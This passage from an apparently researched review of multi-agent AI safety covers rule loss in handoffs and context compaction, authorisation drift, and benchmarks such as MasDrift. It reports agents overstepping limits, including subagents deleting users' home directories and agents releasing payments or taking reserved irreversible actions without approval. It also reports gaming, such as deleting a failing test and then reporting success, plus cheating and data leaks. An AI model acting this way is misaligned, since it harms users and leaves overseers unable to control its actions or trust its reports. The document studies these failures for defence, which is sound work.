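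Further tests by Liu and colleagues support this. None of the twelve separate effects in the table remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When they added 84 scenarios adapted from public benchmarks, the effect of rewording became clear for three models (16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek) and stayed near zero for Claude. The total effect replicated less well. On the added scenarios alone, it fell from 30 points to 10 for Gemini and from 21 to −6 for DeepSeek. It also varied with the planner, which was Claude Haiku 4.5 in most of these runs. When Gemini filled both roles, the total effect in the main scenarios was 66 points.

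Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect on GPT-4o-mini to refusals. The executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner had refused, and 78.6% of the time when the planner had written out steps. But refusals cannot account for the whole 23-point fall in the table, which comes from reworded requests. The planner refused only 8.9% of those, compared with 46.7% of plain requests. Even if the executor would otherwise have complied every time the planner refused, and each refusal prevented it, compliance would have fallen by only about 9 points. Something else in the planner's output must have made the executor less likely to comply, or made its answers look less harmful to the judge.

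The evidence on apparent approval is also mixed. In a separate test, replacing the statement of approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently cut compliance from 60% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and to 23.3% for DeepSeek. A neutral prompt that didn't mention approval raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance to 70% and lowered DeepSeek's to 46.7%. Telling an executor to check for itself therefore helps a great deal, but it is less clear that the claim of approval caused the harm. A payments agent told in its prompt that the manager has approved a batch should still check the record for the approval.

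The exact rates deserve little weight. The models were small and had no tools, so they could only write text. Three AI judges disagreed about what counted as compliance, and their rates for one executor differed by as much as 28 points. Some requests may also have sounded harmless because, once reworded, they no longer asked for anything clearly harmful.

None of this overturns the result of Shen and colleagues, who gave single agents and teams the same starting task. The gap they measured between the two is the total effect of a particular team design, which is the right number for a company about to use that design. It is not a prediction for teams with a different planner, prompt or model.

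### Is a single agent the right standard?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) defend this comparison in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their follow-up study tested mostly newer Claude models and found that the gap between teams and single agents did not steadily narrow. They treat the single agent as the target because it stands in for a well-aligned decision-maker with all the information. The team and the single agent also use the same model, so any gap comes from how the team works, not from differences in training.

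Single agents break rules too. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents with the relevant policy in their prompts still broke it in 40.7% of risky cases, with rates from 25% to 85% depending on the model. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents kept fewer of their constraints as tasks grew longer and tools became less reliable, even when nobody was trying to mislead them. Companies often use teams because a task is too long for one agent, so a single agent's good behavior on a short task may not predict how it would behave on the full task.

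A single agent is not a useful baseline for rules that it cannot follow alone, such as separation of duties. If one agent both prepared and approved a payment, it would break that rule however carefully it worked. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites advice from Microsoft to use several agents for this reason, with one preparing transactions and another validating them. It also quotes a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

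The comparison also cannot explain an individual failure, because a single agent might have broken the same rule. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in companies' agent systems, sets a stricter test for attributing a violation to the interaction between agents. An investigator must identify where the agents interacted, show how that interaction helped cause the violation, establish that the rule was broken, and cite the steps in the trace that connect the interaction to the violation. Shen and colleagues have this kind of evidence for a few runs, such as the one with the reversed ranking code, but only averages for the rest.

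Comparing a team with a single agent measures what changes when a task moves to a team. But a team can match a single agent and still break the rules far too often, so whether it is good enough to use depends on its own rate of violations.

### What the ethics scores measure

The consultancy's ethics score measures only how well a proposal fits a rubric based on Claude's constitution. The rubric's eight parts are about equality, dignity, discrimination, cruelty, universal rights, and personal, intellectual and economic freedoms. None is specifically about honesty or obeying the law, although several scenarios come from cases of fraud, cheating on emissions tests or evading export controls. The human raters are only a partial check on this, because their instructions used categories adapted from the same rubric.

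The software scores are more concrete but narrow. A program that treats every patient gets a perfect ethics score on the sepsis task, because only missed cases lower the score. A hospital would also worry about unnecessary treatment and beds that other patients need.

People can also disagree about whether a change in behaviour is for the worse. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone or in groups of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, all six found the harm more acceptable after a group discussion. This supports the finding that groups judge differently from individuals, but a strict utilitarian would call the groups' answers an improvement.

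Even so, the consultancy's low scores do not depend on subtle distinctions in moral theory, because a plan to target borrowers because they are poor and keep them refinancing would fail most ethical standards, and probably the bank's own policies.

### Goals that cannot both be met

The agents also cannot meet every requirement of the software tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues show this for their versions of the tasks. The sepsis program must catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than 1,000 dollars per patient, or 100,000 dollars for the 100 patients in the test. Of those patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each. That comes to 108,000 dollars, which is over the limit before the program discharges anyone.

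In the news task, a full list of 50 articles can't meet either target. The program should bring in 5 million views with at most 5% misinformation, but the 50 most popular articles bring in only about 4.3 million. Only 45 of the 90 test articles are legitimate, so any list of 50 must include at least 5 misinformation articles, or 10%.

When no program can meet both targets, a lower ethics score shows which target a team gave up more of, not that the team broke a rule it could have kept. Calling the cautious end of the range "aligned" is a judgement about priorities. It is easy to defend when the alternative is missed sepsis, but the task does not rank the targets. The best response might be to tell the client that the targets conflict and ask which matters more, but an agent would get no credit for this in either score, because both come from running the finished program.

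These experiments therefore test how teams weigh competing goals more than whether a constraint holds across a pipeline. The rule that a manager must approve payments is different because the agents can obey it by waiting when the manager is away, and a late payment does not excuse breaking it. The bank scenario comes closer to testing such a rule, since the agents could always decline to recommend discrimination, even if declining lowered their business score.

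### Evidence from other models and tasks

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that agents could keep. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests with limits on which tools and data the agents may use, and the study as a whole covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for data, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. Part of the difference may arise because each team member has its own permissions, so a team can break a rule by letting the wrong member use a tool, which a single agent cannot do. Still, this is the closest thing to a replication beyond Claude, and the difference is in the same direction as for Opus 4.1.

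Teams' compliance with policies can vary greatly depending on the model. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in teams where each agent knew only its own department's policies. Claude Opus 4.6 teams broke a policy in 13.8% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini teams did so in 97.5%, so it is risky to apply one model's results to another. These figures don't measure how a single agent with all the policies would have performed.

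*TeamBench* (2026), which covers 13 models, found that teams rarely beat single agents on average, and that agents assigned to verify the work often accepted work that failed. A company that uses a team might therefore take on a greater risk of broken rules without getting better results.

Teams sometimes do better than a single agent. Claude's compliance was lower in the pipeline of Liu and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues report that some teams on the bank and sepsis tasks found solutions with a high ethics score and a moderate business score, which many clients would prefer to a refusal. A team may also find more of the relevant facts. When Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave bank compliance cases to a small open model, an orchestrator with subagents uncovered the fact that triggered a rule in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for a single agent. The team then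 lost 22 of those 27 facts in handoffs between agents, while the single agent lost none.

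## How requirements lose force when work is handed over

Li and Wang tested a team of agents that lost most of the facts it had found. The agents that had to act never received the facts that should have triggered a rule, so the team failed without any agent defying one. Rules can be lost in the same way, because an agent writes each handoff anew and chooses what to keep, what to shorten and how firmly to state it.

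### Constraint drift

Li and colleagues use the term constraint drift for the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" during a run. They define a constraint as having operational force when it is available as an agent acts, it is attached to the authority under which the agent proposes the action, the system can check it against the action's real effects, and someone can later reconstruct why the action was allowed. Drift occurs when any of these conditions weakens, even if the rule still appears in the first prompt and the closing report.

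They distinguish five modes, which the payments pipeline could show as follows:

| Mode | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | The orchestrator's summary leaves out the approval rule |
| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to prepare a batch turns into permission to release it |
| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool calls | An account number appears in a message to the screening agent |
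| Accountability drift | Records of actions | The log shows a payment but not whose approval it relied on |
| Utility-induced drift | Optimising for success | An agent trained to pay on time treats the approval rule as one cost among others |

The modes overlap, and Li and colleagues offer them as an aid to diagnosis rather than a complete list. Accountability drift differs from the rest because someone may have approved a payment even if no record of the approval remains. In that case, the company followed the rule but can no longer show that it did.

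Constraint drift also differs from reward hacking and prompt injection, which are better known. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in how people or programs score its work. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Drift can happen without a flawed score or an attacker. The rule was right when someone stated it, but it later stopped governing what the agents did.

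Drift and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. One of Li and colleagues' examples of utility-induced drift is a coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success, which is also a textbook case of reward hacking. One test is to restate the rule to the agent. If the agent then complies, it had lost the rule, but if it still deletes the test, the problem is its goal. The timing of the misbehaviour can also help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that lost anti-cheating rules as they summarised their own work. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so losing the rules cannot explain why they began.

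### From "do not pay" to "a formality"

Suppose the records agent reports that the manager has not approved today's payments and that nobody should release them until she does, even if she is away. The suppliers expect their money today, so the orchestrator tells the payments agent that the manager's approval is a formality that will follow later, and that the batch can go out. The payments agent notes that approval is outstanding and releases the payments.

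Both messages mention the manager's approval, but only the first makes it a condition for paying. The second mentions it as a remark, although she approved nothing in between. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a document that a company may not share before a security review. The paper separates semantic availability, where the information is still there, from operational preservation, where it still limits what the next agent may do. The first does not guarantee the second, so someone who searched the orchestrator's message for the word "approval" would find it and might wrongly conclude that the rule had survived.

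Sun and colleagues call an unmet condition of this kind a blocker and describe it with four fields, z = (s, q, o, f):

- **Stop status (s):** the batch must not go out.
- **Prerequisite (q):** the manager has to approve this batch.
- **Owner (o):** only the manager can give that approval.
- **Fallback (f):** until then, hold the batch and ask her.

### What happens to a blocker in a handoff

Sun and colleagues tested handoffs with a pipeline in which a reviewer with the full record identifies the blocker, a second model call writes the handoff, and an executor chooses from a fixed set of actions. The executor sees the handoff and the goal but not the full policy or the true state of the approval. The tasks are invented office cases, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. The main experiment has 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker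 in every episode, so later failures come from the handoff or the executor.

The researchers varied how the second stage wrote the handoff. They count a blocker as deactivated if the handoff omits it, presents it as a caveat, postpones it, or drops the fields an agent would need to act on it. A forbidden action is one that the original record rules out.

| What the handoff did | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
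|---|---|---|
| Passed on the blocker in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the unresolved approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the record repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed the record in a format that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

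The second row shows what Sun and colleagues call ownership deferral, in which a named person's duty becomes something for the next agent to look into. In the payments case, "the manager must approve" would become "payments to confirm approval if needed". Ownership deferral led to forbidden actions most often, although repeated compression deactivated more blockers.

These rates do not show how often ordinary pipelines fail, because the researchers designed each condition to put a particular kind of pressure on the handoff and, for repeated compression, had a model simulate several stages within one reply. They also told the executor to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as no obstacle, which largely explains why softened blockers led to forbidden actions. The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of how well agents write handoffs, because the researchers supplied the blocker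 themselves in that condition.

A smaller test of summarising is closer to everyday work. A light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions, while a normal summary with two simulated handoffs deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of 48 episodes.

The scoring seems sound overall. Five AI judges, blinded to how each handoff was produced, classified the blocker as deactivated in 90% of the weakened handoffs and 2% of the intact ones. They agreed with the automatic checker much less often on whether a handoff still named the owner, so figures for that field are less reliable.

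### Which words restore the blocker

Sun and colleagues then added fields back to weakened handoffs, with 64 episodes for each version:

| Added to the handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Owner only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Telling the executor what was missing, without telling it to stop, barely helped. This is the clearest evidence that mentioning a condition differs from enforcing it. However, the stop status was especially effective because the executor had been instructed to obey explicit blockers.

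A handoff needs more than the stop status. An agent that knows only that it must not pay cannot tell when payment becomes allowed. From the prerequisite and the owner, it can learn what would lift the block and who can lift it, and the fallback gives it something useful to do in the meantime. The experiment could not show these benefits, because the approval never arrived and the executor acted only once.

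In another test, Sun and colleagues replayed the same 64 weakened handoffs through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs of each version. Restoring all four fields cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero and raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%. Leaving the handoffs unchanged but telling the executor to check for authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. A stricter prompt cut them to zero, but 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker.

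### Why a good outcome can hide a bad handoff

A test of only the final action would give the repaired handoffs and the cautious executor about the same score. Yet the same damaged handoffs led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs with one prompt and 1.6% with another. A company that tested its pipeline with the cautious prompt would learn little about how the pipeline would behave after someone changed that prompt or replaced the model behind the payments agent.

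Other agents may also read the damaged text. Even if the payments agent checks the record and waits, the remark that approval is a formality may stay in a shared file, where an agent that plans next month's payments or prepares an audit can find it. Sun and colleagues did not test what happens when several agents reuse one handoff, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Privacy breaches can stay hidden in the same way. Li and colleagues analysed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection of agent tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Sensitive data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and through the final output in 27.2%.

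A check before acting is still worth having, but it helps only if the agent knows what to check. The payments agent can look for an approval in every run, but it has no reason to look for a change in a supplier's ownership that only the records agent has seen. The handoff may be the only way it learns of facts like this.

### Lost facts in bank checks

Li and Wang's experiment is about facts of this kind. Banks must establish who their customers are, who really owns a customer company, and whether anyone involved appears on a sanctions list. Li and Wang gave 100 such cases, each with written policy rules that code can check, to a single agent, a fixed sequence of three agents, and an orchestrator with subagents. In the two team designs, an agent saw a tool's result only if it had made the call itself, so it relied on written handoffs for everything else.

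The table covers cases in which a team had to carry the deciding fact across two handoffs. It gives the number of facts lost out of those found:

| Architecture | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Fixed sequence | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent has zero losses by definition because it never hands work over. GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger model, lost one fact in each team design, so the difference between 3% and 6% is not meaningful. The large losses all come from Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model now well behind current ones.

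In two of the cases, losing a fact led to opposite errors. In one, a customer company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. The orchestrator's team, running Qwen, found the relevant fact in 10 of 25 runs but lost it in 8 of those, leaving the owner unscreened. In the other, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public office makes bribery a particular concern. The customer's date of birth and nationality differ from that person's, which shows that they are not the same person. The team found this mismatch in 16 of 25 runs but lost it in 14 of those, and then escalated the case unnecessarily.

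Both mistakes have the same cause, but they would have different consequences for the payments company. If the note about a supplier's new owner is lost, the company may pay a firm that it should have screened again. If the records agent establishes that a near match on the sanctions list is a different firm, but that finding is lost, an honest supplier goes unpaid. Telling the payments agent to be more cautious would make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

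The study is much less informative about how often teams end up breaking policy. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison (1.3%) completed the task, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly. In each group of about 100 runs, between 37 and 54 stopped before the agents had finished. Single agents did barely better than teams, so most failures must have had causes other than handoffs. Li and Wang acknowledge that they have not shown the effect in the strongest models or outside bank checks, and that better instructions for writing handoffs might reduce it.

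### When an agent summarises its own work

An agent can also hand work over to itself. When its context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise everything so far and deletes the original, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. An orchestrator on a long job may go through it many times, and each summary could omit or weaken rules that the user typed near the start, even if no other agent is involved.

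In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Across a larger set of tests, mostly with open models, summaries kept only 17% of users' instructions about how to do a task.

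Compaction does most damage to rules that exist only in the context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was fully visible, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models tend to refuse such requests even without a rule. Constraints that developers train into a model therefore seem to survive compaction far better than a company's own rules, and all four payment rules depend at least partly on what the company has written.

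Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, whichever model was acting, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4 wrote them. GLM-5.1 went from 7% with its own summaries to 53% with DeepSeek's. Each pairing had only 15 runs, and the acting model clearly made some difference too. Testing the payments agent alone would still miss much of the risk, because its compliance depends heavily on which model writes the summary.

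These summaries were unusually short. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words. But Salle and colleagues found that ordinary summaries also lost rules in long coding tasks, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Of three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, the first summary omitted about one on average and the tenth about two. A rule missing from one summary rarely comes back, because the next summary starts from text that lacks it.

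Scores on the coding tasks mostly held up, since an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it can't reread a rule that appeared only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 sessions with real users, where summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to touch. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions but may then do the task incorrectly.

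### Facts that travel without their limits

A summary can also keep a fact and lose the conditions on its use. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tests this with 36 scenarios that contain 72 such conditions, including limits on who may learn a fact, bans on disclosing it, warnings that it is unconfirmed, and notes that someone shared it privately. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that study found that handoff summaries keep the facts and drop the conditions. In the payments case, an account number might reach the orchestrator's summary without the note that it must stay in finance, and the screening agent would have no reason to treat it as confidential.

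The missing condition may be who said something. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes that agents store for later tasks, using pairs of histories that contained the same claim. In one history the claim came from the user, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool or the assistant itself. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, at least some notes gave the second kind of claim more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of those claims. Agents could record an orchestrator's suggestion to raise the 50,000-dollar limit as the company's decision, and next month's agents would then apply a higher limit that the company never approved.

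### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest fix is to keep the rules separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any standing instructions, and attach the list to each new summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen copied the rule word for word into the context after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero.

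But when Wang and colleagues repeated the email-deletion rule right after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. A list of the user's instructions also leaves out whatever the agents discover as they work. It would include "a manager must approve every batch" but not the finding that today's batch has no approval or the news about the supplier's owner. The agents have to record those themselves, and the four fields of Sun and colleagues are useful for this. Someone must also be able to remove an entry, or the batch will stay blocked after the manager has approved it.

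A fixed format is not enough by itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared free-text handoffs with structured ones, using the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker. The final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free text and 56.2% with structure. The format that worked well for Sun and colleagues had places for the parts of a blocker, and an agent still had to fill them in correctly. (Signing a list of requirements prevents later changes to it, but an entry that the orchestrator misread stays wrong.)

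For facts that agents discover, it also matters what the writer of a handoff can see. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu also tested a chain in which the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds, and one in which every agent received that record instead of a note. Let M be the average score of the single agent, R that of the ordinary chain, C that of the chain whose writers saw the record, and F that of the chain that passed on the record itself. Then

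M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The terms on the right are the losses from changing agents, from compressing once, and from compressing text that was already compressed. For GPT-6.1-sol, on the ten games where it lost most, the total loss was 2.59 points on a five-point scale. Changing agents caused no loss (−0.05), compressing once caused a loss of 0.82, and repeated compression caused a loss of 1.82, or 70% of the total. Asking for a better-organised note helped little. The games are about knowledge rather than constraints, but the result suggests that an orchestrator should write each briefing from the original record instead of from its previous briefing. This matters most for patterns no single agent can see, such as a series of invoices that looks suspicious only as a whole.

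### Do better models remove the problem?

Better models lose less in several of these studies. GPT-4.1-mini lost far fewer facts than Qwen2.5-32B. In Salle and colleagues' coding tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex left an average of 2.73 of the three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning took no forbidden actions in 68 of Sun and colleagues' episodes.

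The trend is uneven. The same GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning took forbidden actions in 17.6% of its episodes, and extended reasoning also raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate from 43.1% to 58.3%. In Zhan and colleagues' tests of stored notes, two leading commercial models were at opposite ends of the range, with GPT-5.5 giving claims too much authority in 5.2% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because it stored fewer claims of any kind. Opus 4.6 did best on the coding rules but still lost one rule in every two summaries, which is too often for a rule such as requiring a manager to approve payments.

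Of these studies, only Liu's includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models. GPT-6-astra, the strongest of the six models tested, still lost 19% of what a single agent would have learned, compared with 48% for the worst model. It lost almost nothing in games it could work out within two rounds. Its losses came in harder games, which weaker models could hardly learn even with a full memory. If constraints are lost in handoffs the same way, better models will make today's pipelines more reliable, but the losses will reappear when companies give them longer and more complicated jobs.

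## How permission to act widens through delegation

Handing an agent a goal does not authorise it to do whatever would achieve that goal. If the orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay the suppliers but leaves out the rule requiring approval, the agent may conclude that releasing the money is part of its job. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorisation drift, meaning that a limit on the agents' authority is weakened or lost before it reaches the agent it should constrain.

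Authority also differs from access, which is what the software lets an agent do. The payments agent has access to the bank's release tool from the start, because it will need the tool once the manager approves.

### The Codex file deletions

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026 with an "ultra" mode that lets the flagship model, Sol, delegate work to other models (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Shumer was using Ultra mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for a cleanup task. A subagent meant to review the work reportedly got the location wrong and ran a command to delete the whole home directory, which Shumer stopped partway.

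eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a similar case described by another developer, Joey Kudish. Sol finished the task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from the home directory.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", most of which involved users who had turned on full access and were running Codex without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the machine. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given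 full access*, OpenAI said this was extremely rare but should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that a fix followed in August.

Xu and colleagues present the Shumer case as a real example of authorisation drift. It shows the difference between access and authority, since a user who turns on full access and asks for a cleanup has not authorised an agent to delete everything. It is weaker evidence that delegation caused the problem, because Sottiaux's statement does not mention subagents and a single agent could confuse two folders just as easily. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar loss with a rival company's model. Kudish's case is better evidence about delegation because the wrong path was in a handoff,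 but it rests on one user's account. Whatever the cause, a subagent with permission to delete files only inside the project folder could not have done this damage.

### Authority that can only narrow

The principle behind such limits, according to Xu and colleagues, is that delegation may copy or narrow the authority that the user granted, but may not create authority, widen it or activate it early. Finished preparation does not count as permission, and neither does an agent's role or agreement among the agents. For example, a complete, checked batch of payments and the orchestrator's approval do not give a payments agent the authority to pay.

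*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the principle to capability systems, a computer security design that Dennis and Van Horn proposed in the 1960s. A capability is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use a particular resource, and one program can pass it to another. Passing on a weaker version of a token proved harder than passing on the token itself. Macaroons, a 2014 design for web credentials, made this practical by letting a holder add conditions, such as an expiry time, before passing the credential on. Capabilities also help with the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad permissions misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. An orchestrator that holds the user's credentials is in the same position as that program.

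Wei and Xiong define authority as a grant, γ, with four main parts. C is the set of effects it permits, O the obligations that someone must meet first, X the limits on which sources may fill in details, and Δ the conditions under which it stays valid, such as a deadline. A second grant γ′ narrows γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if

C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ implies Δ.

When an agent passes on a grant, the new grant permits no additional effects and keeps every condition. Suppose the company's grant permits paying the suppliers in today's batch, requires the manager's approval and expires at midnight. The orchestrator may pass on a grant that covers only half the suppliers or also requires a completed sanctions search, but it may not add a supplier, extend the deadline or drop the approval requirement.

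Their theorem concerns a chain of such grants, starting from an original grant γ₀. If every delegation narrows the grant before it, and a checkpoint verifies each grant and tests every call against it, then every grant in the chain satisfies γ ≤ γ₀, and the checkpoints never permit an effect outside C₀. The proof is by induction. The original grant satisfies γ₀ ≤ γ₀. If a grant is no wider than γ₀, narrowing it again keeps it no wider than γ₀, because a subset of a subset is still a subset and the conditions only accumulate. Every permitted call falls within the grant that the agent presented, and therefore within the original grant.

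Most of the practical difficulty is in meeting the theorem's assumptions. Grants must be signed so that no agent can forge or alter them. Ordinary messages must carry no authority, so the orchestrator's remark that approval is a formality would not change any agent's permissions. Every effect must also pass through a checkpoint. This fails when an agent has full access to a computer's command line.

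The checkpoint needs an accurate description of what each call does. If a tool called "update status" also caused the bank to send money, a check of its stated effects would let the payment through. Wei and Xiong consider this the hardest requirement, because the descriptions of outside services may be wrong. The credential must also include the actual limits on the permission. Permission to send one summary to Alice can become a general credential for sending mail, and a later system may check only that this credential is valid. Each system has then verified something without enforcing the original limit.

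Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem does not protect limits on totals, which agents can exceed together while each stays within its own grant. The theorem also takes the original grant as given, even if the user described it badly. And a chain of grants that narrows to nothing still satisfies the theorem, although no agent in it can do any work.

Wei and Xiong specify their model but don't measure it in use. They cite a technical report on cA2A, which adds credentials that narrow permissions to a common protocol for messages between agents. Its developers tested it on 5,400 generated delegation chains, and verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to Wei and Xiong, developers lack a shared vocabulary for the permissions they want to narrow.

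### Testing delegation without an attacker

MasDrift, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, measures how often agents overstep when nobody enforces any of this. Its 600 invented office tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines preparation the user wants with actions the user has reserved. In one task, which is almost the same as the payments example, the user asks the agents to review pending payments, compare them with purchase orders and delivery records, flag anomalies and prepare a batch for approval. The reserved actions are paying the vendors, emailing them confirmations, marking the payments as in progress and posting them to the ledger.

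The agents have working tools for the reserved actions as well as the permitted ones. An average task has about eleven tools, four required steps and three reserved actions, and nearly all the reserved actions are irreversible. The benchmark contains no malicious agents or planted instructions, so any pressure to overstep comes from trying to finish the task.

Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with nine arrangements of agents: a single agent, networks of two, four and eight peers, hierarchies with one, two and three levels of supervisors, and versions of the four-peer network and the two-level hierarchy with specialised roles. They used five models, plus a mixed team with Sol as its lead and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position. Ordinary code determined whether a reserved action had taken effect. The averages for the five models, without any defence, were as follows:

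| Arrangement | Tool calls per run | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 6 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 10 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 10 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 15 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 33 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 69 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Across all arrangements of each type, agents carried out reserved actions in 0.7% of tasks in peer networks and 11.7% in hierarchies. Hierarchies also completed far more tasks, so a company that compared only completion rates would choose the riskier design. Adding a third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the violation rate by eight. Specialised roles did not help. The two-level version had a compliance worker to flag anything that overstepped the user's limits, yet its agents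 took reserved actions in 12.6% of tasks.

Part of the increase comes from agents making more calls. Reserved actions made up about 0.1% of tool calls for single agents and peers, 0.5% with one level of supervisors, and 1.1% with either two or three levels. Adding a third level therefore did not make each call more likely to overstep, but the agents made twice as many calls. The increase from a single agent to a two-level hierarchy comes mostly from a larger share of calls overstepping.

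Xu and colleagues attribute this change to supervisors restating the user's request for the workers. A peer that receives the request can act on the user's own words, while a worker has only its supervisor's version. But some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. The single agent's prompt made it responsible "for staying within what the user asked for". Workers were told to stay within the task they received, but also to "use all relevant workspace tools" that the task implied, and supervisors had to keep using relevant tools for reading, checking and drafting before they finished. However, every handoff from a supervisor had to include a heading for the limits of the user's authorisation, which should have made the hierarchies safer.

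Peer networks were not safer on every measure. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, peers disclosed sensitive information to someone not permitted to see it in 9.5% to 18% of tasks, a rate similar to or higher than that of hierarchies. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because 22% of the disclosures the AI judge flagged in a validation test were false alarms.

### Lost limits and ignored limits

The same judge compared the user's limit with each handoff and recorded where the limit first weakened or disappeared. It placed 88% of the losses at the first handoff, and 72% even in three-level hierarchies. Teams led by Sol account for three quarters of all recorded losses, so the pattern is less general than it looks. For DeepSeek, only 53% of losses came at the first handoff.

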